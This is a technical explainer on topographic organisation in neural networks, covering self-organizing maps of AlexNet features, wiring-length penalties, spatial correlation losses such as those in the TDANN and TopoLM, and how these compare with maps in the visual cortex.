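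The controls indicate that the order came from what AlexNet had learned. The large zones did not appear in maps fitted to the same layer of an untrained AlexNet or directly to the pixels, or in maps whose units had random weights. The zones still appeared in maps with two to three times as many units. Versions of AlexNet trained without category labels gave similar but less clear-cut maps, so the labels are not essential.

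The SOM differed from the human brain in several ways. The brain has one zone for big objects, one for small objects, and one for animals of all sizes. The SOM had four zones because it also separated big animals from small ones. Unlike the brain, it had a distinct region for cars but none for bodies. When the researchers left faces out of the comparison, units that preferred bodies appeared exactly where the face units were. Two other groups that mapped AlexNet's features with somewhat different methods did report body regions, so the lack of one here may depend on the method.

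The experiment makes the second account of the brain more plausible by showing that patches for faces and scenes can arise without any mechanism specific to them. It is weak evidence about how the brain develops, and Doshi and Konkle do not present the algorithm as a model of that development. They also judged much of the resemblance by eye, and call for measures that compare whole maps numerically.

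### What a flat map loses

Fitting a SOM leaves the network unchanged. The 400 map units are new prototypes, each a point in activation space with one value for each of the 4,096 AlexNet units. The face patch on the map shows that face images lie close together in that space. The patch contains none of AlexNet's units, so deleting it would not affect AlexNet.

A SOM can still be useful for examining a layer. *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps* (2023) fits maps to the activations of different layers and tests several measures of how strongly each layer represents a given concept. For such uses, it matters whether the map is faithful to the activation space.

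A flat map of a high-dimensional space has to separate some neighbouring points, because each position on the map has too few adjacent positions. Suppose the data are 1,000 points in a 10 by 10 by 10 block, where most points have six nearest neighbours. The block contains 2,700 pairs of neighbours, but a 32 by 32 square grid, which is big enough for all the points, has only 1,984 pairs of adjacent positions. Any arrangement of the points on the grid therefore separates at least 716 pairs of neighbours, more than a quarter of the total. The mismatch is greater in higher dimensions, since a point inside a ten-dimensional block has 20 nearest neighbours and a position on a square grid still has at most four.

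The result of fitting a self-organizing map (SOM) depends on how many dimensions the data occupy, which can be far fewer than the number of units. *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* fitted SOMs to layers of networks for different senses. The maps for vision, touch and hearing kept neighbouring stimuli together, and the paper contrasts them with "disordered maps" that do not.

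Two parts of a map that are far apart may represent similar inputs, and adjacent units can be far apart in activation space if there is a gap in the data. Researchers commonly shade the map by the distance between each unit's weights and those of its neighbours, which makes such gaps visible. They can also check any surprising pattern against the original space. Doshi and Konkle did this when the brain's three-zone layout was missing from their map. They found that it was also missing from AlexNet's distances between images, so its absence came from AlexNet's features and not from flattening them.

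### Moving the network's own units

A map can also show a network's own units. It then arranges the units' response profiles instead of the inputs, and each dot is a unit in the network that researchers can inspect or switch off.

Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, compared 11 ways of arranging a trained network's units in a topographic layout. They wanted images like the maps doctors use to show electrical activity on the scalp. An earlier paper, *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps* (2019), had tried training a speech network to have an ordered layout, but its features remained scattered over too many regions to interpret. Arranging the units after training works for any network, including one already in use.

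Their main test case was a small handwritten-digit classifier with 128 hidden units. For each hidden unit, they took its average activation for each digit and subtracted its average over all digits, which gave a profile of ten numbers. They then placed units with similar profiles close together and made one picture per digit, with red for units more active than average and blue for units less active.

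The researchers fitted a 12 by 12 SOM to the profiles and moved each unit to the position of its best match on the map. This split groups of units that were active together into several separate regions, because Kohonen's algorithm makes neighbouring map units alike but doesn't stop distant ones from becoming alike too. The best pictures came from UMAP, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and tries to keep each point's nearest neighbours close. A second step spread the units out evenly. Pictures scored higher if they had large, clear patches of colour, so the scores measured readability more than how faithfully a picture preserved distances.

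Krug and colleagues tested whether the maps could reveal mistakes that they had planted:

- In a set of clothing images, they relabelled 90% of the T-shirts in the test data as trousers. The map for "trousers" that the network got wrong looked very like the map for T-shirts that it got right, which pointed to the false labels.
- In the digit data, they relabelled 90% of the zeros in the training data as ones. The maps for zeros that the network classified correctly and incorrectly then looked almost the same.

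The second pattern is ambiguous because it also appeared when a network could not tell two classes apart, such as sneakers and ankle boots. Someone who did not already know about the false labels would have to look at the images to find the cause.

They also looked for bias in VGG16, an image classifier that developers often build into other systems. They gave it faces from FairFace, a dataset balanced by race, age and gender, and mapped one of its layers. The maps for the seven racial categories were clearly easier to tell apart than maps for seven random groups of faces, and only the "Latino-Hispanic" map was hard to distinguish from a random one. The researchers call this a racial bias in the representation, but add that a system built on VGG16 need not make biased decisions. This caveat is sensible, because a layer that responds to colour will distinguish skin tones whether or not anything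 later uses the difference. They recommend using the maps to choose which biases to test for.

In all these cases, one could get the same information by comparing the average activations directly, without laying out the units. The layout makes the comparison visible at a glance. It could matter more if individual regions had their own functions, but Krug and colleagues did not investigate what each region does, leaving that for future work.

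### Maps of language models

Researchers have recently drawn many maps of language models, mostly with methods other than Kohonen's self-organizing map (SOM). *GENIUS* uses a 10 by 10 SOM to map 295 user prompts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. This map shows how varied the prompts were, not how the agent's language model works inside.

Maps of sparse autoencoder latents are more common. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, explain how to build a global map of a model's features from these latents. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) maps 36,864 latents from one layer of SmolLM2, a small language model. Another language model wrote a short description of each latent from the 16 passages that activated it most, and the researchers placed the latents according to embeddings of these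 descriptions. Two latents are therefore neighbours if their descriptions have similar meanings, even if their directions are at right angles and they are never active together. A latent with a wrong description will be in the wrong place.

Placing latents by their directions avoids this problem, but the directions still have to be flattened into two dimensions. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* that flat UMAP pictures of SAE directions often have "misleading neighborhood distortions". They prefer to examine the latents for a few chosen concepts closely instead of mapping the whole dictionary.

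Nordfors (2026), in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, instead rearranged a language model's own units. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, has 64 layers with 17,408 such units each. Nordfors estimated how strongly each unit responds to the language of a text, to its topic, and to abstract patterns that occur across topics, such as a tipping point. Nordfors then sorted each layer's units by their mixture of the three responses, but does not disclose the estimation method.

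Sorting would produce smooth bands of colour within a layer whatever the model had learned, but it does not create the differences between layers, so those are more informative. Units for language were most prominent in the first and last layers, units for topics further in, and units for abstract patterns in the middle. Nordfors found this arrangement in all 30 models mapped, although in the Gemma 4 models it was confined to the first layers. In OLMo-2-7B, it had formed within the first 51 billion of 3,896 billion training tokens.

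Nordfors also tested whether the units matter. Setting the roughly 4% of units most associated with tipping points to zero stopped the model from recognizing a tipping point in a text about a collapsing ecosystem, though it still identified the subject as ecology. Silencing the ecology units had the opposite effect, and silencing the same number of random units changed neither answer. This is better evidence than the picture, but the effect was not perfectly selective, since the model also described the text as "ecological nonsense" when the tipping-point units were silenced. Most units contribute to several patterns and topics, so the silenced sets overlap and are not separate regions. The test, like a functional localizer, did not require a map.

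### Putting the map inside training

A map fitted after training cannot change which features the network learns. Running Kohonen's algorithm during training can make the network's own units form a map. Researchers have combined such maps with classifiers for years, as in *Classifier with Hierarchical Topographical Maps as Internal Representation* (2014), but in deep networks this has usually reduced accuracy a lot.

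Dehghani, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Credit-Based Self Organizing Maps*, traced much of the loss to how the algorithm chooses its best match. They worked with ResNet-18, a convolutional image classifier, and arranged the filters of each layer on a sheet. In the version closest to Kohonen's, the filter with the highest average activation on a batch of images wins. The algorithm then pulls the weights of the other filters toward the winner's:

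$$w_j \leftarrow w_j + \alpha\, e^{-d(j,c)^2/2\sigma^2}\,(w_c - w_j)$$

where $c$ is the winning filter. The pull is toward the winner's weights and not toward the input, so a filter that keeps winning turns its neighbours into near copies of itself. A filter for plain patches of colour, for example, might be active on most photographs without helping much to identify what is in them.

The credit-based version changes only the choice of winner. After each batch, it computes the gradient of the classification error with respect to each filter's weights and picks the filter with the largest gradient. All filters take an ordinary training step to reduce the error before any are pulled toward the winner. The trained network runs like an ordinary ResNet-18, with no extra computation.

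When the winner was the most active filter, a small group of filters won most of the time, and the first layer filled up with detectors of coloured blobs. With the credit-based rule, most first-layer filters detected edges of various orientations. Dehghani and colleagues measured the classification error immediately before and after each pull. Pulls toward the most active filter consistently increased the error, while credit-based pulls did much less harm.

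With the credit-based rule, accuracy on ImageNet was 11% lower than for an ordinary ResNet-18, compared with 27% lower with the activation-based rule. It was 26% lower for the network of Margalit and colleagues, which was trained to give nearby units similar responses; the credit-based network also matched monkey and human data better. Filters with similar preferences clustered in both early and late layers, with some clusters for faces, bodies and places. The researchers also describe pinwheel-like patterns in the early layers, but the first layer has only 64 filters on an 8 by 8 sheet, too few to establish a resemblance to the millimetre-scale maps in V1.

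The size of a gradient is an imperfect measure of a filter's usefulness, because it reflects how much a small change to the filter would affect the error. A filter that is essential but already well tuned may therefore have a small gradient. Dehghani and colleagues also have no proof that their procedure settles into a stable map, although it did so in all their experiments. They note that none exists even for Kohonen's original algorithm on grids of more than one dimension. They suggest that local structure could make networks easier to interpret and let engineers target clusters linked to harmful outputs, but they did not test either idea. Their experiments measured accuracy, map structure and similarity to the brain.

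## Penalizing long connections

Another way to get a map is to give every unit a position and penalize the length of connections, so that training finds an arrangement that keeps them short. The idea comes from neuroscience, where the leading explanation for the maps in the cortex is that they keep the connections between neurons short.

### Maps as economical packing

Longer nerve fibres take up more space and energy, and signals travelling along them arrive later and weaker. *Retinotopic scaffolding of high-level vision* (Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut, 2025) estimates how large a spherical brain of 100 billion neurons would have to be. If every neuron had a fibre to every other, its radius would be more than 8 kilometres. With a realistic 10,000 connections per neuron, but to partners at random distances, the brain would still be metres across, so most connections have to be short.

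Chklovskii and Koulakov (2004), in *Maps in the Brain*, use this cost to explain cortical maps. Moving the cells of a cortical area to random positions while keeping every connection between them would change only the total length of fibre. Each cell would still receive the same signals, so the area would compute what it did before, just as a layer does after one renumbers its units. They argue that if evolution selected maps over scrambled layouts with the same connections, it must have done so because maps need less fibre. The argument leaves out chemical signals that spread by diffusion, and it assumes that evolution selected the maps.

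The hypothesis also predicts what kind of map an area should have, given how its cells connect. In the simplest model, each cell responds mainly to one eye and has eight connections. If four go to cells for the same eye and four to cells for the other, an even mixture needs the least fibre. If five go to cells for the same eye and three to cells for the other, stripes need less fibre than a mixture. Patches need less than stripes once one eye has fewer than about 40% of the cells, and in macaques the stripes change to patches near that point.

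For orientation preference, the layout that minimizes connection length depends on how strongly connections are biased toward cells with similar preferences. In Chklovskii and Koulakov's simulations, a strong bias gave a smooth map without pinwheels, a weaker bias gave a map with pinwheels, and no bias gave a salt-and-pepper layout, as in rodents.

### Do the maps do anything?

Scattered layouts are hard to reconcile with the view that vision depends on an orderly map. One suggestion was that rodents' V1 is too small or too simple for columns. *Origins of Functional Organization in the Visual Cortex* cites the gray squirrel as evidence against this, because it lacks pinwheels even though its V1 is about as large as that of some animals that have them. The review adds that rabbits lack orientation columns even though their V1, at 80 square millimetres, is larger than the 60 square millimetre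 V1 of tree shrews, which have them.

Horton and Adams reviewed fifty years of research on cortical columns in 2005 and came to "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function". According to *The life of the cortical column*, they based this on comparisons between species, conflicting evidence and ambiguities in the concept itself. Purves and colleagues had gone further, calling columnar patterns "an incidental consequence of the rules of synapse formation" in a passage quoted in *Möbius-strip-like columnar functional connections are revealed in somato-sensory receptive field centroids*.

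Much of this criticism does not affect the wiring hypothesis, because the hypothesis gives the map no role in computation. A cortex with the same connections but scrambled neuron positions would support vision equally well. Even if Horton and Adams are right that columns do nothing for vision, columns could still reduce the amount of nerve fibre needed. Purves and colleagues do offer a competing explanation, in which the maps are a side effect of growth and evolution need not have favoured them.

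Chklovskii and Koulakov explain the salt-and-pepper cortex of rodents by saying that rodent cells must connect differently from cat cells, despite having similar tuning. *Visual cortical areas of the mouse* states the resulting prediction that connections in such a cortex should show no preference for any particular orientation. The paper also describes small subnetworks of mouse cells that connect preferentially with one another. If the cells in a subnetwork also share an orientation preference, scattering them wastes fibre, which would count against the hypothesis.

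The layout of cells in mouse visual cortex is also not completely random. In *Spatial clustering of tuning in mouse primary visual cortex*, Ringach, Mineault and colleagues (2016) measured cells' preferences for orientation and fineness of detail together. The similarity of these preferences fell with distance, a weak but significant effect, and cells at different depths also clustered. They describe the layout as a degraded version of the layout in other mammals.

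*Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections* challenges this idea more directly. It used a computer to rearrange the parts of two known networks, the macaque cortex and the nerve clusters of the worm *C. elegans*, 50 times each. Every run found a layout with less total wiring than the real one. The brain evidently does not minimize wiring overall, though the macaque test concerned the placement of whole areas and not the maps inside them. Chklovskii and Koulakov had allowed for this by claiming only that evolution prefers the shorter of two otherwise equal layouts, which is plausible but much harder to refute.

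### A price on distance

In artificial networks, researchers can test directly whether charging for length produces a map. Jacobs and Jordan did so in 1992 with small, fully connected networks, in *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*. The simplest form of the method adds one term to the training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ measures the network's errors, $w_{ij}$ is the weight between units $i$ and $j$, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, and $\lambda$ controls the strength of the wiring penalty.

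Take four hidden units in a row at positions 1 to 4, and two input units, P at position 1.5 and Q at position 3.5. Hidden units a and c use only P, while b and d use only Q, and every weight in use is 1. Counting only distance along the row, two possible orders cost:

| Hidden unit | Input used | Distance in the order a, b, c, d | Distance in the order a, c, b, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | P | 0.5 | 0.5 |
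| b | Q | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| c | P | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| d | Q | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 4 | 2 |

The layer computes the same function in both orders, but the second order has half the penalty because units with the same input sit next to each other and close to that input. The penalty therefore breaks the layer's permutation symmetry.

Ordinary training changes weights without swapping units, but it can reach a similar result. The penalty pulls each weight toward zero with strength $\lambda d_{ij}$. For the hidden unit at position 2, the pull on a weight from Q is three times the pull on a weight from P. If both inputs would serve the task equally well, the units at positions 1 and 2 will probably end up using P, and the units at positions 3 and 4 will probably end up using Q.

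Short wiring gives neighbours common inputs but does not guarantee that they respond alike, because the penalty ignores the sign of a weight. Units a and c could have weights of 1 and −1 on P with the same penalty, and in a ReLU network without biases they would then never be active together.

Truong and Hasson report that adjacent units in Jacobs and Jordan's networks developed similar tuning and that the connections became sparser. When the output units for identifying an object and for locating it were in separate places, the hidden units also divided into a "what" region and a "where" region.

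### The Interactive Topographic Network

In *A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in primate high-level visual cortex*, Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2022) applied a similar penalty to a network that processes photographs. Their Interactive Topographic Network starts with ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network that they had already trained on faces, objects and scenes. Its output feeds three more layers that model the higher visual areas of the brain. Each has a 32 by 32 sheet of excitatory units, which can only raise the activity of others, and a matching sheet of inhibitory units, which can only lower it. Units also connect to others in their own layer, and only excitatory units send signals to the next layer.

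The penalty on the connections between two sheets, or within one, is

$$L_w = \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}^2\,\frac{w_{ij}^2}{1 + w_{ij}^2}$$

Doubling a connection's length quadruples its penalty, but the penalty levels off as the weight grows. A weight of 1 incurs half the maximum penalty for its length, and a weight of 3 incurs 90%. A few strong, long connections therefore incur a smaller penalty than they would under the simple version.

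Blauch and colleagues trained the three layers on 150,000 images in 300 categories. The network correctly identified 86.4% of faces, 81.8% of objects and 65.9% of scenes. Each layer developed clusters of units for faces, objects and scenes, at roughly matching positions across layers. The correlation between units' responses fell smoothly with the distance between them, even for images of objects alone, so the units were organized more finely than by the three broad categories.

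To test what the clusters did, the researchers silenced a circle of units covering 20% of the last layer, centred on the peak preference for one category. Recognition in that category suffered most, but recognition in the other two also got significantly worse. Silencing the most selective 20% of units, regardless of location, had similar effects, so the circle's imperfect fit to the cluster does not fully explain the damage to other categories. Every neighbourhood of about 100 units also carried some information for telling one face from another, one object from another and one scene from another. One kind of processing was concentrated in each cluster, but it would be a mistake to call the face cluster the network's face module.

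The wiring penalty alone produced only a weak map. A clear map depended on restricting the signs of the weights, especially on the rule that connections between layers must be excitatory. This fits the four-unit example, because neighbours with common inputs can't have opposite responses to them if weights can't be negative. For each version of the network, the researchers chose the value of $\lambda$ that gave the strongest map, so the comparison is good evidence of which constraints can produce order but little evidence of how much order a given wiring penalty will produce.

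In their 2025 model, Blauch and colleagues added a penalty for long connections from an earlier layer that preserves the layout of the image, and trained on scenes that mostly filled more of the view than the faces and objects did. Clusters for faces and scenes then formed at opposite ends of the map in run after run. Without the penalty, clusters still formed in every run, but in different places. Reusing one network's map on another would need some similar way to fix the layout.

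Margalit and colleagues trained networks to favor similar responses in nearby units, as a proxy for short wiring, and found that this also shortened the connections between areas.

### Circuits visible in the wiring

The networks so far were models of the brain. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, wanted networks that people could understand by looking at a drawing of their connections. They suspected that ordinary networks are less modular than brains because permutation symmetry makes a connection between any two units in adjacent layers equally cheap. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, uses the simple penalty of weight times distance, with

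$$d_{ij} = A\,|x_i - x_j| + y$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the units' positions along their layers and $y$ is the gap between layers. When $A$ is zero, all connections between adjacent layers have the same length, and the penalty only encourages small weights. Researchers call this L1 regularization, and it is a standard way to make a network sparse.

The method also swaps units during training:

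1. Every 200 training steps, score each unit by the total absolute size of its incoming and outgoing weights.
2. For each of the highest-scoring units in a layer, find the unit in the same layer whose place it could take with the greatest saving in wiring.
3. If there is a saving, exchange the two units' positions along with all their weights.

A swap only renumbers units, so it can't increase the error. It also reaches arrangements that gradual training may miss. For example, a swap changes the order a, b, c, d into a, c, b, d in one step. To make the same change by adjusting weights, units b and c would have to gradually exchange functions, and the error would probably rise along the way.

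On small tasks, the drawings revealed a good deal. One network had to compute two outputs, one from the second and fourth inputs and the other from the first and third. It split into two parallel parts with no visible connection between them. Another learned

$$y = \sqrt{(x_1 - x_2)^2 + (x_3 - x_4)^2}$$

and had a layer with a single active unit, whose activation closely tracked the sum under the root. A third learned to multiply the 24 possible reorderings of four objects. It used nine units to represent each reordering, the number that a mathematical theory of such operations suggests, and one of the nine recorded whether the reordering was even or odd.

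A network for addition modulo 59, where sums wrap around as on a clock with 59 hours, formed a tree with three branches, two of which arranged the numbers in circles. Removing a single branch cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare the branches to voters who correct one another's errors by majority. The comparison seems loose, because a majority vote among three reliable voters should survive the loss of one, whereas each branch seems to supply a necessary part. The branches were easy to find in the drawing of the network, but working out how they cooperate still took an experiment.

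The penalty lowered accuracy only slightly on handwritten digits, from 98.5% to 98.0%, and left it at 100% on three other tasks. On the formulas, the error remained low but rose by up to about eleven times. Tiny changes to the starting weights, with a standard deviation of one millionth, also led to visibly different circuits for modular addition.

It is hard to tell how much of the clarity came from locality. On one regression problem, Liu and colleagues compared the full method with versions that left out the distance term, the swaps or both. With neither, L1 regularization alone gave a fairly sparse network without clear modules. The full method gave the simplest drawing, though they judged this by eye. When they deleted small weights to see how few the network needed, the version without swaps did as well as the full method, so the swaps seem mainly to make the drawing simpler.

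A clear drawing also doesn't guarantee that single units have clear meanings. Liu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to infer a multiplier from one worked example and apply it to a new number. They could immediately see which units were active, but pairs of units encoded the multiplier together nonlinearly, and no single unit fully determined it.

### A recurrent network in a box

*Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings* (Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues, 2023) describes a recurrent network of 100 units placed in a three-dimensional box. Recurrent means that the units feed signals back to one another over time. The network received a goal as input, had to retain it through a delay, and then selected which of two moves led toward it.

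Achterberg and colleagues use a penalty that multiplies each weight by the distance it spans and by its communicability, a measure of how easily signals can pass between the two units by all routes, direct and indirect. The trained networks were modular and "small-world", meaning that units connected mostly within local groups but any unit could reach any other in a few steps. Units with similar functions tended to lie near each other. Many units responded to mixtures of task variables, such as the goal together with the available choices, which makes them hard to label individually. Achterberg and colleagues regard this mixed code as an efficient use of units.

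### Fixed local connections

A penalty lets the network keep a long connection if it is useful enough. Some designs instead rule long connections out. *Topoformer* does this inside the attention heads of a transformer. Where an ordinary head multiplies only the matching dimensions of a query $q$ and a key $k$, *Topoformer* arranges the dimensions of both on a grid and computes

$$\sum_j k_j \sum_{i \in N(j)} q_i$$

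where $N(j)$ is a circle of grid positions around $j$. Each key dimension thus meets the sum of a small pool of query dimensions. Neighbouring pools overlap heavily, which encourages smooth patterns in both lists. The paper calls this spatial querying. A second change, spatial reweighting, lets each unit in the head's output draw only on nearby positions in the values. To get a clear map, the researchers had to start these local weights at large positive values, which recalls the need for excitatory connections in the Interactive Topographic Network.

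The first experiment used a one-layer model with 400 dimensions, trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. Spatial querying produced topographic organization in the queries and keys, and spatial reweighting extended it to the values and outputs. Accuracy was 83% for an ordinary model, 81% with spatial querying and 75% with both changes.

The larger test used a 16-layer version of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. On GLUE, a collection of language tests, the topographic version scored 75.3, against 76.9 for an ordinary model with one attention head per layer and 78.1 for one with several. *Topoformer* uses a single head because several heads would have no order among themselves, so one drawback of the map is losing the extra heads. The drop was larger than average on a test of how similar two sentences are, where the score fell from 82.1 to 75.1.

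The researchers then looked for linguistic meaning in the maps, using eight sets of 76 sentences. Contrasts between animate and inanimate, concrete and abstract, and visual and motor sentences produced clear patterns of preference, while contrasts in grammar produced much weaker ones. Even for the clear contrasts, the average activity across the map was very similar for both kinds of sentence, so the preferences were small differences on top of a largely shared response. The smoothness of the maps made the patterns easy to see, but the paper acknowledges that the dimensions along which the maps vary are not easy to interpret.

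Qian and colleagues (2024) added local links to convolutional networks in *Local lateral connectivity is sufficient for replicating cortex-like topographical organization...* They arranged each layer's channels on a sheet and blended each channel's output with those of its neighbours. Blending unrelated features would blur both, so training favours putting compatible features side by side. Truong and Hasson list these networks among those with cortex-like patterns, and note that such networks also have lower effective dimensionality.

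However, blending makes neighbouring channels similar even before training. If two uncorrelated channels of equal variance each keep 80% of their own output and take 20% of the other's, their correlation rises to 0.47. A fair test of what such a network has learned therefore needs an untrained network with the same blending as a control.

### Small networks so far

The Interactive Topographic Network has about 6,000 units in its three mapped layers, and the ResNet-50 that feeds them has no wiring penalty. The 2025 model trains all its parts together, but it uses the smaller ResNet-18 and only two mapped layers. All the experiments in *Seeing is Believing* ran on a laptop processor in at most two hours, and its transformer represented each token with 32 numbers. The largest language model in this group, the 16-layer *Topoformer*, took 12 hours to train.

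Liu and colleagues asked in 2023 whether their method would work on large language models, perhaps by fine-tuning an existing one. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used the method with algorithms that search a network for the parts responsible for a given behaviour. Nobody appears to have trained a language model of current size with a penalty on connection length. Weight-sparse transformers, language models that keep most weights at zero, serve a similar purpose, but they limit the number of connections rather than their length.

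Computing the penalty is unlikely to be the obstacle to using it on larger networks, since it adds only a few operations per weight at each training step. Keeping diagrams of those networks readable may be harder. A drawing with a few dozen visible connections can be read at a glance, but a layer with millions of connections would fill the page even if all were short.

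## Training nearby units to respond alike

A penalty on connection length makes neighbouring units respond alike indirectly, by giving them common inputs. Researchers can also train for this similarity directly by giving each unit a fixed position on a grid and adding a spatial loss to the training objective. The loss is low when nearby units respond more alike than distant ones. Researchers first used this method to model the visual cortex and have since applied it to language models.

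### The correlation loss

In *TopoLM*, Rathi and colleagues compute the spatial loss of each layer as

$$SL = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \text{corr}(r, d)\big)$$

For each pair of units, the list $r$ holds the correlation between their response profiles on the current batch of inputs. The list $d$ holds the inverse of their distance on the grid, which is 1 for units one step apart and 1/2 for units two steps apart. corr is the ordinary correlation between the two lists. The loss is 0 if similarity rises linearly with inverse distance, 0.5 if the two are uncorrelated, and 1 if similarity falls linearly with inverse distance.

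Take four units in a row. The table gives the correlation for each pair and its inverse distance in two possible orders:

| Pair | Correlation of responses | Inverse distance in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Inverse distance in the order 1, 3, 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.4 | 1/2 | 1 |
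| 3 and 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 1/2 |

In the first order, the correlation between the two lists is 0.98, so the loss is about 0.01. Swapping the middle two units lowers the correlation to 0.11 and raises the loss to about 0.45. Each unit still responds as it did before, so the task part of the objective is the same for both orders.

The network can't make such a swap during training, because the positions stay fixed. Training instead adjusts the weights until each unit's responses suit its position. The full objective is

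$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \sum_k \alpha_k\, SL_k$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of the spatial loss in layer $k$. If the task works best when neighbouring units do different things, the two terms conflict, and $\alpha_k$ determines which one matters more.

The function corr is unaffected by the overall level of the numbers, so halving all six correlations in the table would leave the loss at 0.01. Neighbours only need to be more similar than distant units. An earlier version of the loss instead penalized the absolute difference between each pair's correlation and its inverse distance, $1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is now the distance itself. Margalit and colleagues found that this version works badly on small sheets. Inverse distance is close to 1 for all short distances, so on a small sheet nearly every pair of units would have to respond almost identically.

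### A model of the visual cortex

The Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Network (TDANN), which Margalit and colleagues published in 2024, established the method. It is a ResNet-18 with a separate sheet for each convolutional layer after the first. The sheet sizes are based on the human visual cortex. The fourth layer stands for V1 and has a sheet of 13 square centimetres, and the ninth stands for the region that contains the face and place patches. The training task, SimCLR, uses no labels and teaches the network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs. The spatial loss has a weight of 0.25 in every layer and omits the factor of one half, a change that affects only its scale.

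Convolutional networks pose a special problem for this method. Because the units in a channel share their weights, a change that makes one unit more like its neighbours also changes units all over the sheet. If the positions are arbitrary, there may be no set of weights that makes the whole sheet smooth. Margalit and colleagues therefore arranged the positions before the main training run:

1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-18 on the task alone.
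2. They placed its units so that each sheet preserved the layout of the image.
3. Within small neighbourhoods, they swapped random pairs of units and undid any swap that made nearby units less alike in their responses to striped patterns.
4. They fixed the positions, reset all the weights to random values, and trained the network again with both losses.

The spatial loss lowered accuracy somewhat. With a simple classifier on top, the TDANN identified 43.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 48.5% for the same network without the spatial loss. This suggests that most of the 26% gap Dehghani and colleagues reported between the TDANN and an ordinary ResNet-18 comes from training without labels, not from the spatial loss.

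To test the V1-like layer, Margalit and colleagues showed it striped patterns at eight orientations. They compared it with macaque data, with the network that lacked the spatial loss, and with two self-organizing maps (SOMs). The ranges below cover networks with different random starting weights:

| | Smoothness of orientation map | Pinwheels per squared column spacing | Sharply tuned units |
|---|---|---|---|
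| Macaque V1 | 0.68 | about 3.1 | 45% |
| TDANN | 0.64–0.83 | 2.0–2.3 | 20–31% |
| Same network, no spatial loss | 0.28–0.39 | 0.2–0.8 | 35–50% |
| SOM of hand-picked features | 0.92 | 3.7–4.5 | none |
| SOM of AlexNet's first layer | 0.81–0.86 | none | none |

Both SOMs were smoother than the cortex, and neither had any sharply tuned units. The network without the spatial loss is the most informative control because its units have the same prearranged positions as the TDANN's. Those positions alone produce some smoothness, and the spatial loss roughly doubles it. But the loss also made the share of sharply tuned units less like the cortex's. The TDANN's columns are about 3.5 millimetres apart, compared with about 1 millimetre in the macaque, so the table counts pinwheels relative to column spacing.

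For the later layer, the researchers used 1,440 images of faces, bodies, written characters, places and objects to compare the network with scans of eight people. The network formed a few patches for each category, and neither their number nor their area differed significantly from the human data. Its face and body regions overlapped about as much as in people, but its face and place regions overlapped much less, with overlap scores of 0.14 to 0.26 compared with just over 0.4 in people. The network also had patches for objects, which the human data lacked, and a large central place patch with face patches on either side, an arrangement that Margalit and colleagues did not find in people.

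The category patches depended on the training task as well as the spatial loss. When Margalit and colleagues trained the network on category labels and kept the spatial weight the same, no patches formed, and the smoothness of the face map fell from 0.44 to 0.09. Training on noise or simple artificial images produced V1-like maps but no category patches.

The task also explains much of the difference in effective dimensionality. Without a spatial loss, the later layer had a dimensionality of 76.8 after training on labels and 27.8 after training with SimCLR. Adding the spatial loss to SimCLR lowered it to 13.2, below the human value of 16.7.

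The spatial loss helped the network predict brain activity when the researchers paired each unit with a single point in a brain scan, but not when each prediction could combine many units. The loss therefore seems to have changed how features are divided among units more than which features the network has.

Because the TDANN has no penalty on connections, Margalit and colleagues estimated its wiring after training. For each photograph, they found the most active units in two adjacent layers, then calculated the total length of the imaginary fibres needed to link them. When active units form clusters, a few fibres can connect them all. A higher spatial weight shortened the wiring but lowered accuracy.

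Margalit and colleagues chose the spatial weight by comparing networks with brain data, so the matches are partly the result of tuning. But the same weight had to fit many measures in two brain areas, and weights between 0.1 and 0.25 worked well for most of them. Tuning one number to fit most of these measures is harder than tuning it to fit one.

### A language model on a grid

Rathi and colleagues applied the same principle to a language model similar to GPT-2 small, with 12 blocks that each contain an attention layer and a feedforward layer. Each of these 24 layers has 784 outputs, arranged in a 28 by 28 grid. The researchers tried many weights for the spatial loss and chose 2.5, because lower weights gave too little order and higher ones harmed the model's performance.

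A sheet of 784 units has 306,936 pairs. To save computation, each training step uses only five randomly chosen neighbourhoods per layer, each reaching five steps in every direction from its centre. A neighbourhood has at most 121 units and 7,260 pairs, so five of them require about an eighth of the work. As a result, the loss never includes pairs of units more than ten steps apart.

Rathi and colleagues scrambled each layer's positions separately because layers that share a residual stream can easily pass one pattern along. When they trained a version without scrambling, the same pattern of noun and verb clusters spread through the whole network.

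The researchers trained *TopoLM* and a control without the spatial loss on 10 billion tokens of web text. The final loss on new text was 3.075 for *TopoLM* and 2.966 for the control. These losses represent the same average uncertainty as a choice among 21.7 equally likely next tokens for *TopoLM* and 19.4 for the control.

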